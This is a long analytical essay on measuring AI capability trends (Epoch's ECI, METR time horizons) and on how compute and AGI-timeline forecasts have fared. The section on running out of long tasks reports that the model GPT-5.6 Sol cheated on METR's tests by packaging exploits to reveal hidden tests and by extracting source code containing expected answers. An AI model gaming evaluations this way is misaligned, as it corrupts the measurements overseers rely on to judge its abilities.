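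*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) started as an attempt to forecast capability milestones and became an audit of the evidence for such forecasts. It found these problems in the wider record, and found that many repeated observations depended on a few sources.

The usual remedy is to estimate a single ability score from many benchmarks. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) does this to track what AI services cost at a given quality, because no benchmark covers every model and old ones keep dropping out. It first sets the scale with ten anchor benchmarks, so that newer benchmarks with few results don't distort it.

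### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) drew on nearly 40 benchmarks at its launch, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test takers and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. ECI treats each benchmark as one question. In its basic form, the method assumes that

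expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

Each model has an ability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, a. A computer adjusts these numbers until the expected scores match the recorded ones as closely as possible. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link their tests.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.15, both invented for illustration. The abilities in this table are 14 points apart, which is a year of progress at the current rate:

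| Ability | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 122 | 1.5% |
| 136 | 11% |
| 150 | 50% |
| 164 | 89% |
| 178 | 98.5% |

Someone who followed only this benchmark would see a slow year, two years of rapid progress and then a stall, although ability rose steadily throughout.

One ECI point is a twentieth of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) points out that the choice of scale for a hidden quantity like this is arbitrary. Changing the zero point or the unit size wouldn't affect a comparison of growth rates, since both rates would change by the same factor. Stretching the upper part of the scale would change the comparison, and there is no external measure of capability to rule this out. But the linear trend isn't built into the method, since Ho and colleagues found it without giving their statistical model any dates or compute figures.

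### The faster growth since 2024

Epoch AI fits separate lines to the models that set records before and after reasoning training was introduced. The older line covers ten models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and rises 6 points a year. The newer line covers thirteen, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and rises 14 points a year. It also starts almost 5 points higher, equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. The grouping is rough because Epoch AI counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model.

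The timing of the speed-up is less certain than the speed-up itself. An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, found that the index's growth rate rose by 90% in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. It also found that the growth rate of METR's time horizon rose by 40%, but in October 2024.

In April 2026 Epoch AI compared how well eight curves predicted later results. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured its errors over the following months, then added one more observation and repeated the test. Fitting two separate lines worked best on three of the four measures, including ECI. Those three rely heavily on mathematics and programming, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers.

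The exception was WeirdML, where a single line fitted best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Developers may not have trained models for such conditions. But WeirdML had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a break in the trend could easily have gone undetected.

The newer ECI line has passed one small test. For 3 September 2026 it gives 165.3, with a 90% prediction interval of 162 to 171, and Epoch AI later scored GPT-6 Astra at 166. That date is only three months after the last model used in the fit. For 1 January 2027 the line gives 170, with an interval of 166 to 176. Scores also shift by about a point as Epoch AI adds results. GPT-5.6 Sol's score, for example, rose from 161.1 at the start of September to 162 two weeks later.

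### How METR measures a time horizon

METR makes its scale easier to interpret by expressing a task's difficulty as the time a skilled person needs for it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity attempt the tasks under timed conditions. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times.
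2. If there are no reliable times for a task, METR uses an expert's estimate or times from its own quality checks.
3. An AI agent attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
4. METR fits a logistic curve to the agent's success rate against human time, and reads off where it crosses 50% or 80%.

The curve is

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, h is about 12 hours, and a β of 0.6 roughly reproduces METR's results. The curve then gives an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, with success rates of 82% on one-hour tasks and 40% on 24-hour tasks.

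A horizon of 12 hours refers to how long the tasks take people. Agents are usually several times faster at tasks they complete, so it doesn't mean that the agent works unsupervised for 12 hours. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of similar length, and the rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. On tasks that took people 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

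*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that growth might have sped up in 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks. The doubling time is now 196 days if the series starts in 2019, 131 days from 2023, and 89 days from 2024.

Part of that change came from the switch to a new task suite. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old suite. The new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper.

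### How much the result depends on the analysis

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tests how much reasonable modelling choices would change its time horizon estimates. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was the most affected, because that model was closest to the limit of the task suite.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours |
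| Every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 hours |
| Other curve shapes | As low as about 8 hours |
| Correction for errors in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, with the correction | 5 hours 20 minutes |

In the second row, better results on easy tasks counterintuitively lower the horizon because of how the curve is fitted. The standard curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, so when a model fails some, the fit flattens the whole curve. The flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, and there are too few long tasks to prevent this. A separate fitting error, which METR corrected in March 2026, had also flattened the curves and inflated recent horizons by up to 20%.

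The private-only result differs mainly because it excludes RE-Bench, a set of five public machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on these tasks, and METR considers the scores legitimate, but this is still a large effect for so few tasks.

Human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are therefore likely to be too long. METR corrects for this by adding artificial noise and extrapolating backwards, but warns against putting much weight on the exact numbers. Most of the alternative estimates stayed within the original confidence intervals, which often span a factor of two in each direction.

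Equal multiples of human time may not be equal increases in difficulty for an AI either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) fitted a flexible curve relating the time a task takes humans to its difficulty for AI, and found it almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The time horizons of frontier models passed through that flat range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which may explain some of the rapid growth measured since 2024. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the trend is exponential.

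Other critics focus on the small number of tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that mattered most in 2025. The tasks' topics are public, so a developer could raise its model's measured horizon by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objects that the confidence intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was obviously better. One of METR's researchers, replying to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, said the team had made roughly the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars.

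METR's main defence is that the long-run slope can be accurate even if each individual horizon estimate is poor. METR (2026) notes that the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length. That is 13 doublings, so a factor-of-two error at one end of the series would change the doubling time by only 8%. This argument is convincing for the trend since 2019 but weaker for the trend since 2024. The horizon rose from 5 minutes for GPT-4o to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which is six doublings, so the same error would change the rate by about 17%.

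### Running out of long tasks

The suite has 31 tasks that take a person at least eight hours, and METR has measured human times for only five of them. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five tasks take 16 hours or more. No task takes more than 30 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* called the suite nearly saturated. METR now labels measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and it reported "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview.

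With GPT-5.6 Sol, the answer depended mostly on how METR treated cheating. The model had packaged exploits into intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests, and in another task it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated its 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
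| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The usual rule probably underestimates the model's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several informative long tasks. Based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, METR judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

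Extrapolating the trend in time horizons can't settle the matter. Extending Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon to GPT-5.6 Sol's release in July 2026 gives 21 hours at the slowest of METR's three doubling times and 40 hours at the fastest, and both figures lie within the first two intervals.

### Projecting to a working month

METR's original paper projected when AI systems would reach a 50% horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. The same projection from Claude Opus 4.6 takes three steps:

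1. Divide the target by the starting horizon: 167 ÷ 12 = 13.9.
2. Convert that into doublings: log₂ 13.9 = 3.8.
3. Multiply by the doubling time and add the result to the model's release date, 5 February 2026.

This takes 338 days if the doubling time is 89 days, 498 days if it is 131, and 745 days if it is 196. The table also shows the calculation for the corrected private-task estimate of 5 hours 20 minutes and for an 80% success rate.

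| Starting point | 89 days | 131 days | 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours at 50% | January 2027 | June 2027 | February 2028 |
| 5 hours 20 minutes at 50% | April 2027 | November 2027 | October 2028 |
| 70 minutes at 80% | November 2027 | August 2028 | December 2029 |

Cutting the starting horizon by more than half delays the middle date by only five months. The doubling time matters more, and requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the date by more than a year at the middle rate. All three dates in the first row are earlier than the original projection of 2030 because Opus 4.6 was already well ahead of the seven-month trend.

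A doubling time near 131 days seems the most sensible default. The 89-day figure rests on a short period and may partly reflect the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found, while the 196-day figure gives a lot of weight to models from before 2023. Nobody could confirm any of these dates with the current suite, because its longest tasks take less than a fifth of a working month.

### Exponential, logistic and faster-than-exponential growth

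METR chose an exponential curve because it fitted horizons up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. It rejected a logistic curve, which grows almost exponentially at first and then levels off, because it saw no sign of a slowdown. When a logistic curve is fitted before a slowdown begins, small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

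Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve using models up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025. They placed the inflection point, where growth stops accelerating, at 6 June 2025. Their curve had a much smaller average squared error than METR's, 27 against 340, but they cautioned that the two weren't directly comparable because they had minimised errors in the time horizon itself. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, which gives the most recent models far less influence.

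Later results have contradicted that curve. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so an inflection in mid-2025, when frontier horizons were around 100 minutes, implies a ceiling of a little over three hours. Claude Opus 4.6 exceeded that ceiling within months, even on the corrected private-task estimate.

Ge and colleagues proposed a second explanation that is harder to dismiss, in which overall capability is the product of two logistic curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning. Each new technology takes over as the previous one levels off, so the product can look exponential for years, but growth continues only while new breakthroughs arrive. Their fit put the inflection point for base models in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. METR has published no robust horizon for any model since then, so a slowdown in reasoning could have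 begun without appearing in its data. ECI shows no slowdown through September, but it measures different tasks.

The case for faster-than-exponential growth starts from the idea that an AI able to do anything a person can would have no limit on the length of its tasks. Its horizon would therefore be infinite, which an exponential curve never reaches. Suppose each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from 131 days. The horizon would then grow from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 167 hours in April 2027, only two months earlier than with a constant doubling time. But it would become infinite after 131 ÷ 0.1 = 1,310 days, in September 2029. If each doubling takes only 5% less time, the horizon would become infinite in 2033.

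Two curves that look nearly the same in 2027 can therefore give very different dates for full automation. METR notes the same sensitivity in the AI Futures timelines model, where a parameter of this kind can move the predicted date of the first automated coder anywhere from 2028 to 2050. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reaches the same conclusion about the horizons themselves. The argument about infinite horizons is a reason to expect acceleration at some point, but it gives very little information about when.

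### What a score implies about real work

Many jobs require far more than 50% reliability. METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. With a β of 0.6, Opus 4.6 would reach 98% only on tasks that take a person about a minute. This figure is very rough because the logistic curve fits easy tasks badly. Measuring a 99% horizon properly would take around 300 varied tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty. In February 2026, the month Opus 4.6 came out, Bengio and colleagues wrote that coding agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour.

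Reliability matters more when work is harder to check. A programmer with good automatic tests can quickly discard failed attempts, but finding an error in a legal opinion or a long-term business decision may take as long as doing the work.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They are self-contained, have clear instructions and can be scored by a program. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, since somebody who already knows the project would often be faster. In the original paper, agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Developers can also use any automatically scored task for reinforcement learning, so models may have had more practice at such tasks than at ordinary work.

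A shorter time horizon on messy tasks need not mean slower growth. If messiness always cut the horizon to a tenth, the horizon on real work would lag the benchmark horizon by 3.3 doublings, or about 14 months at 131 days per doubling. The lag would grow if longer projects were also messier, which seems likely because most projects that last months require people to work together. METR's suite has no tasks that involve a conversation with a person, so even a measured horizon of 167 hours would not show that an AI could replace an employee for a month.

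METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different levels. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. If both kept doubling every 131 days, computer use would trail software by about two years. METR put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

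Even within software, the time a task takes humans doesn't always predict how well models do on it. OpenAI found that the price of freelance programming jobs, which should roughly reflect the hours they take, did not correlate with a model's success on them. METR has no explanation for this.

Evidence from actual use is mixed. Epoch AI found that 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. At its usual rate, ECI would have risen by less than 5 points over those months. Models may have crossed a threshold of usefulness for mathematicians, although some of the increase could reflect a greater willingness to mention AI. By contrast, Epoch AI's polls in June and September detected no rise in the share of American adults affected by cyber incidents after the launch of Claude Fable 5,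 but three months is a short time for a change to appear.

Counting only the firms that pay for AI can make business adoption appear to have stalled while spending is still growing. Understanding AI (2026) reports data on 85,000 customers of the payment processor Ramp. The share paying for Anthropic's services reached 45% but has barely grown since July 2026, and OpenAI's share has been flat since mid-2025. Yet Anthropic's customers from the third quarter of 2025 together spent about ten times as much a year later.

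Spending doesn't show how much work the AI completed, either. To convert horizons into productivity gains, METR would need to know how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking results and fixing them. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of automation, because even if people step in half as often, the remaining failures are likely to be more complicated and take longer to fix.

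## How forecasts built on these trends have fared

Forecasts of training compute and cost are now old enough to compare with what companies did. It is too early to do the same for forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, so a reader can check only the inputs and reasoning behind them. Forecasters have made four kinds of mistakes: they measured the past trend badly, missed a later break in it, misjudged what results the inputs would produce, or defined the outcome too loosely.

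### Two projections of training compute

Extrapolating OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time produces the largest error. By the higher of two estimates, training AlphaGo Zero took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in October 2017. If that growth rate had held, training compute would have doubled 27 times by July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4, and reached about 3 × 10³¹ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the projection is more than 60,000 times too high.

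A guess from around 2021 did far better. Daniel Kokotajlo, now of the AI Futures Project, wrote a story about the coming years in which the best model of 2024 took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. In *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, a podcast interview with Epoch AI's director, Filan noticed that this equals Epoch AI's estimate for Gemini Ultra. Sevilla warns that the estimate could be off by a factor of five. But no model in Epoch AI's data passed 10²⁶ FLOP until February 2025, so the figure held throughout 2024. It implies that training compute grew about 3.6× a year from GPT-3.

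Sevilla offers two guesses about why compute grows steadily enough to extrapolate. The first is that developers don't want to waste a huge run on methods they haven't tried at scale, so they increase size in steps. The second is that they gain by waiting, because the same money will achieve more next year with better algorithms and chips.

The AI Futures Project's forecast of chip supply also looks accurate so far. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that yearly production of AI computing power will grow 2.2× to 2.5× a year. Epoch AI puts the growth in chip sales since 2024 at 2.5× a year.

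### What CSET got right and wrong

In January 2022, Lohn and Musser asked how long the 3.4-month doubling could last. Their report for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) shares the title *AI and Compute* with OpenAI's article. They priced compute at Google's cloud rates, about $450 for a petaFLOPS-day, which is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Then they extended the trend at constant prices:

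| Date | Cost of the largest run on the trend | Comparable expense |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | Over $450 million | |
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion | National Ignition Facility |
| May 2023 | $13 billion | Search for the Higgs boson |
| October 2024 | $450 billion | A year of the Apollo programme, as a share of today's GDP |
| June 2026 | More than US GDP | |

Cheaper chips would have made little difference. The cost would pass GDP in November 2026 if compute per dollar doubled every four years, and in May 2027 if it doubled every two. Chip supply set a similar limit. By December 2025 a single model would have needed every accelerator in every cloud data centre for three years, and a tenfold error in the number of chips would have moved that date by only a year. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, and might have broken already.

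Lohn and Musser were right that the growth in training compute would slow. Bengio and colleagues put the compute cost of a frontier training run at about $500 million in early 2026, roughly the cost on the trend line for the end of 2021. Even though the compute line Lohn and Musser used runs well below AlphaGo Zero, it would have reached about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP by July 2025, which is 1,000 times the estimate for Grok 4.

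Costs had been growing far more slowly than 11.5× a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* puts growth between 2009 and July 2022 at 0.49 orders of magnitude, or 3.1×, a year. Its estimate for "large-scale" systems since September 2015 is only 0.2 orders of magnitude, or 1.6×, a year, with a 90% interval of 0.1 to 0.4 orders of magnitude. The unusually expensive AlphaGo models lowered this estimate. The lower rate would also have produced a poor forecast. Starting from $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020, it gives about $60 million by early 2026, an eighth of the actual figure.

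CSET also expected rising costs, scarce chips and congestion between processors to force a partial turn from growth in compute towards better algorithms, better hardware and narrower applications. Lohn and Musser cited AlphaFold as a model for the future because the protein-folding system had needed only a few weeks on 16 of Google's chips. They also suggested that GPT-4 was late because OpenAI had turned to adapting GPT-3 for products such as its coding tool Codex.

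GPT-4 arrived fourteen months after Lohn and Musser's report, with about 65 times GPT-3's compute. They had estimated that a model with 100 times GPT-3's parameters would take at least 450,000 petaFLOPS-days, or 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and cost about $200 million. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used half that much compute. Lohn and Musser were about right on the next model's scale but underestimated how willing companies were to pay for it.

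CSET expected compute to keep growing, and algorithms have improved a lot since, but in addition to larger training runs rather than in place of them. Growth in training compute fell from 11.5× a year to roughly 5×, which is a real break in the trend but still very fast. A price and a budget are enough to show that a growth rate can't last, but not to predict the rate that follows, and CSET's advice that governments favour talent over spending on compute depended on that later rate.

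### Counting models above legal thresholds

Some decisions require only a projection of inputs. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework used 10²⁶. A regulator planning its hiring needs to know how many models will exceed the threshold, regardless of what those models can do.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, made such a forecast in three steps:

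1. They projected all the compute used for AI. Past training data suggested growth of 6.3× a year and a detailed supply forecast suggested 3.4×. Giving the latter three times the weight produced 4.1×.
2. They assigned 40% of the compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after.
3. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes, using the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

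In that pattern, models ten times as large receive about ten times as much compute in total, so each tenfold range of size contains about the same number of models. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest run is nearly constant, at 14 to 16 a year. But the count above a fixed threshold rises each year, because the largest run keeps growing and more of the range falls above the threshold.

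A rough version of the forecast assumes that the frontier is 0.7 orders of magnitude above 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, as with Grok 4, and rises by 0.61 orders of magnitude a year. The frontier's distances above 10²⁶ FLOP in the four years from 2025 to 2028 then add up to 6.5 orders of magnitude. At 15 models for each order of magnitude, about 97 models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028. Kumar and Manning's own median for that date is 81, with a 90% interval of 45 to 148. For 10²⁵ FLOP, their median is 165, with an interval of 103 to 306.

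Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 10 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. For the start of 2027, its conservative scenario gives about 10 models and its aggressive scenario about 80. If the count grew steadily between the 2027 and 2030 projections, about 120 models would exceed the threshold at the end of 2028, which is within Kumar and Manning's interval. The definitions differ slightly. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model because they share a pre-training run, while a regulator might count two.

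These forecasts are hard to check in 2026. Kumar and Manning reported two public models above 10²⁶ FLOP in April 2025. Grok 4 is a third, GPT-6 Astra is probably a fourth, and Claude Mythos is perhaps a fifth, although the compute figures for the last two are guesses from chip numbers. Epoch AI's median path implies about 23 such models by October 2026. The shortfall could mean that growth is following the conservative scenario, or that developers have stopped publishing the data, in which case five is a minimum.

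The forecasts have been neither confirmed nor refuted, although they predict a number that could be checked. The EU can ask developers for the figures, but to check the forecasts, outsiders would need regulators to publish at least the totals.

### Biological anchors

Forecasting a date for advanced AI requires one more quantity, the compute at which it would arrive. If R is that requirement and C is the compute of today's largest run, then

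years left = log(R ÷ C) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute)

People have long tried to estimate R from the brain. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that in 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, would arrive in 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040.

Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* (2020) refined the idea by estimating how much compute it would take to train a system comparable to the brain. The answer depends on how far ahead the system has to plan, so Cotra made separate estimates for short, medium and long horizons. She added other anchors, including all the computation in animal brains over the course of evolution, and took a weighted average. She then projected chip prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency to estimate when effective compute would reach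 the requirement. Her median estimate was about 2050.

Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, finds that Cotra came close on spending and chip prices. Her main error was in algorithmic efficiency, which she assumed would grow about 1.3× a year, while later estimates are near 3×. Effective compute therefore grew 10.7× a year instead of the 3.6× she projected.

Cotra started from Hernandez and Brown's rate of 1.7× a year for matching AlexNet. She lowered it, reasoning that researchers improve faster on narrow tests they can optimise directly than on a transformative system nobody has built. She said she had spent less time on this part than on any other. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet was an easy problem with few gains left, while frontier models still had plenty of room to improve.

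Suppose the gap between C and R was twelve orders of magnitude in 2020, roughly the gap Alexander describes. If it shrinks by a factor of 3.6 a year, it closes in 21.6 years, and if it shrinks by a factor of 10.7, it closes in 11.7. At the slower rate, an error of 5.5 orders of magnitude in R would shift the closing date by the same ten years.

Tom Davidson's 2023 model kept Cotra's method but added AI's contribution to its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. John Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model and got 2030. *Takeoff speeds update* also reaches a mean of 2030, for full automation of the economy, using growth of about 12× a year instead of 2.5×. The two 2030 results are not independent, because both take their growth rates from Epoch AI and their structure from Davidson.

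### Objections to the anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, rejected the method altogether. He argued that nobody understood the requirement well enough to estimate it, and that a new approach would make the calculation irrelevant before 2050. His first objection concerns R, and his second concerns breaks in the trend.

Alexander replies that the extreme anchors for the requirement cancel out. Keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* argues that averaging helps only when the estimates come from a sound process. It compares the report to an economist whose growth forecast includes both the return of Christ and the arrival of aliens. Even if the two cancel, a prime minister would be right to distrust the rest of the forecast. More than 90% of the evolution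 anchor is computation by nematode worms, which the essay takes as a sign that the method was no longer addressing the question.

The same essay explains when rough estimates work. If a calculation multiplies five numbers and each is independently off by about a factor of two, the result is typically off by less than a factor of five. But if one number is wrong by many orders of magnitude, the result will be too, however carefully the other four were estimated.

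Alexander says no new paradigm has appeared and scaling has mostly held. His critic replies that reasoning models are the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. A commenter disagrees, calling reasoning models a nearly free gain worth about two years of progress. The commenter says this gain couldn't be repeated for long, because using a lot of compute to answer questions soon costs more than hiring people.

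The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that an elaborate model could depend on one or two guesses. He mainly criticised the assumption that chips would keep improving, but also pointed to the thin evidence on algorithms. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, similarly criticised the model for treating quantities such as algorithmic efficiency as single values rather than ranges. Ranges would have widened the forecast, which gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect.

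The error may have affected funding at Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Cotra worked. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky alleges that the 30-year median reflected beliefs that controlled funding there.

Nobody has yet observed how much compute AGI requires. Alexander judges the forecast against current opinion, as he admits when he says the corrected date "matches the current vibes". If AGI needs far more compute than Cotra thought, her date could prove more accurate than her growth rates. If it needs far less, her error about algorithmic progress will have been smaller than her error about the requirement. The growth rates could be measured and corrected within a few years, but the requirement will stay uncertain until a system meets it, and perhaps after that.

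### The Direct Approach

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) tried to estimate the compute requirement from scaling laws instead of from brains. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* uses their framework to forecast dates. The framework starts with a judge who reads a passage and must decide whether a person or a model wrote it. If the judge can't tell after k tokens, the model can stand in for a person on work of that length.

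A scaling law says how much text the judge needs. The model's loss exceeds the loss of an ideal predictor by some amount per token, and this excess is also the average evidence that each token gives an ideal judge. Evidence adds up, so the judge can decide once

k × excess loss ≥ the evidence needed

Chinchilla's figures allow a rough calculation. Its excess loss is 0.157, the sum of its size and data penalties. If the judge wants odds of nine to one, the evidence needed is ln 9, or 2.2, so the judge can identify Chinchilla's text after about 14 tokens. To go undetected for 1,000 tokens, a model needs an excess loss of 0.0022, which is 71 times smaller. Excess loss falls as compute to the power −0.178, so this takes 71^(1/0.178), or about 26 billion, times Chinchilla's compute, which is 1.5 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

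The compute requirement is very sensitive to k because of the exponent, with every tenfold increase in k multiplying it by 10^5.6, or about 400,000. A human judge is worse than an ideal one, and if people need ten times as much text to decide, the requirement falls by the same factor of about 400,000. The original proposal gives a central range of 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and a reasonable upper limit of 10⁴⁰. Effective compute would take 4.3 years to cross the central range if it grew 15× a year, and nine years at 3.6×.

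An obvious objection is that a system can be very good at a job without writing like a person. *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* accepts this and treats the result as an upper bound on the difficulty of training a model to think reliably over long passages. Epoch AI likewise says the model's dates don't represent Epoch's overall view. Treating the result as an upper bound answers the objection, but a forecaster who wants a central estimate must then use judgment to decide how far to lower it. The calculation also extends a scaling law ten orders of magnitude past Chinchilla, while fits that agree on existing data can diverge badly over less than three orders of magnitude.

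*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* replaced the assumptions about investment and algorithms in Epoch AI's model with forecasts from a forecasting tournament. The model still implied transformative AI, meaning AI with dramatic effects on science and the economy, by 2070. When asked directly, the same forecasters gave that less than a 20% chance. They therefore disagreed with Epoch AI mostly about what compute would achieve.

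### Panels and scenarios in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran that tournament, now surveys experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records on general questions). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming it arrives before 2100. The survey uses a demanding definition of AGI, under which AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

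Nobody can check those dates yet, but shorter-range forecasts suggest that the experts are too cautious. In another 2026 report, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Institute says recent benchmark results imply that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This doesn't show that 2050 is too late, since an expert who underestimates test scores can still be right that they mean little for most jobs.

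Forecasters also doubted that progress would speed up. Bengio and colleagues describe a pilot study on whether AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts put the probability at 20% and superforecasters at 8%. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% if AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects. Epoch AI's capability index has risen 2.3 times as fast since late 2024 as before, which makes 8% seem low, although this is less than a threefold speed-up and covers a different period.

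AI researchers' forecasts depend heavily on how the milestone is defined. According to Sarma and colleagues, respondents to one survey gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. These dates were 13 and 48 years earlier, respectively, than those from a survey the year before. Rewording a single definition can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years, more than most compute trends would justify.

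Bengio and colleagues avoid a single date. Their *International AI Safety Report* uses four scenarios from the OECD, all of which it considers plausible:

| Progress after 2025 | AI systems in 2030 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Do tasks that take people hours, unreliably and with much help | Speed of passenger aircraft |
| Slows | Useful assistants with little ability to learn new skills | Discovery of antibiotics |
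| Continues | Complete many month-long professional tasks on computers | Moore's law |
| Accelerates | Match or surpass people in cognitive tasks | DNA sequencing |

Giving a range this wide is honest, but almost any outcome would fall within it, and without probabilities it does little to help planners choose between precautions. Capability scores kept rising through September 2026, so a stall hadn't begun by then. The other three possibilities remain open.

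The same report makes one projection precise enough to test. It starts from systems completing 30-minute software tasks at an 80% success rate and doubles the task length every seven months, reaching hours-long projects by 2027–2028. At that rate, systems would reach 70 minutes about eight and a half months after the report's February 2026 publication. Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month, was already at roughly 70 minutes. The seven-month doubling time fit six years of data fairly well but missed the recent acceleration. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, used a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months.

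### Errors by kind

| Forecast | Kind of error | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Compute doubling every 3.4 months | Missed break | Over 60,000 times too high by July 2025 |
| Task length doubling every seven months | Missed break | About eight months behind at publication |
| Cost of large-scale runs growing 1.6× a year | Wrong trend | Eight times too low by early 2026 |
| Cotra's algorithmic efficiency, 1.3× a year | Wrong trend | About 65 times too low after five years |
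| CSET's turn away from scale | Wrong conversion, from slower growth to a change of strategy | The next GPT used 65 times more compute |
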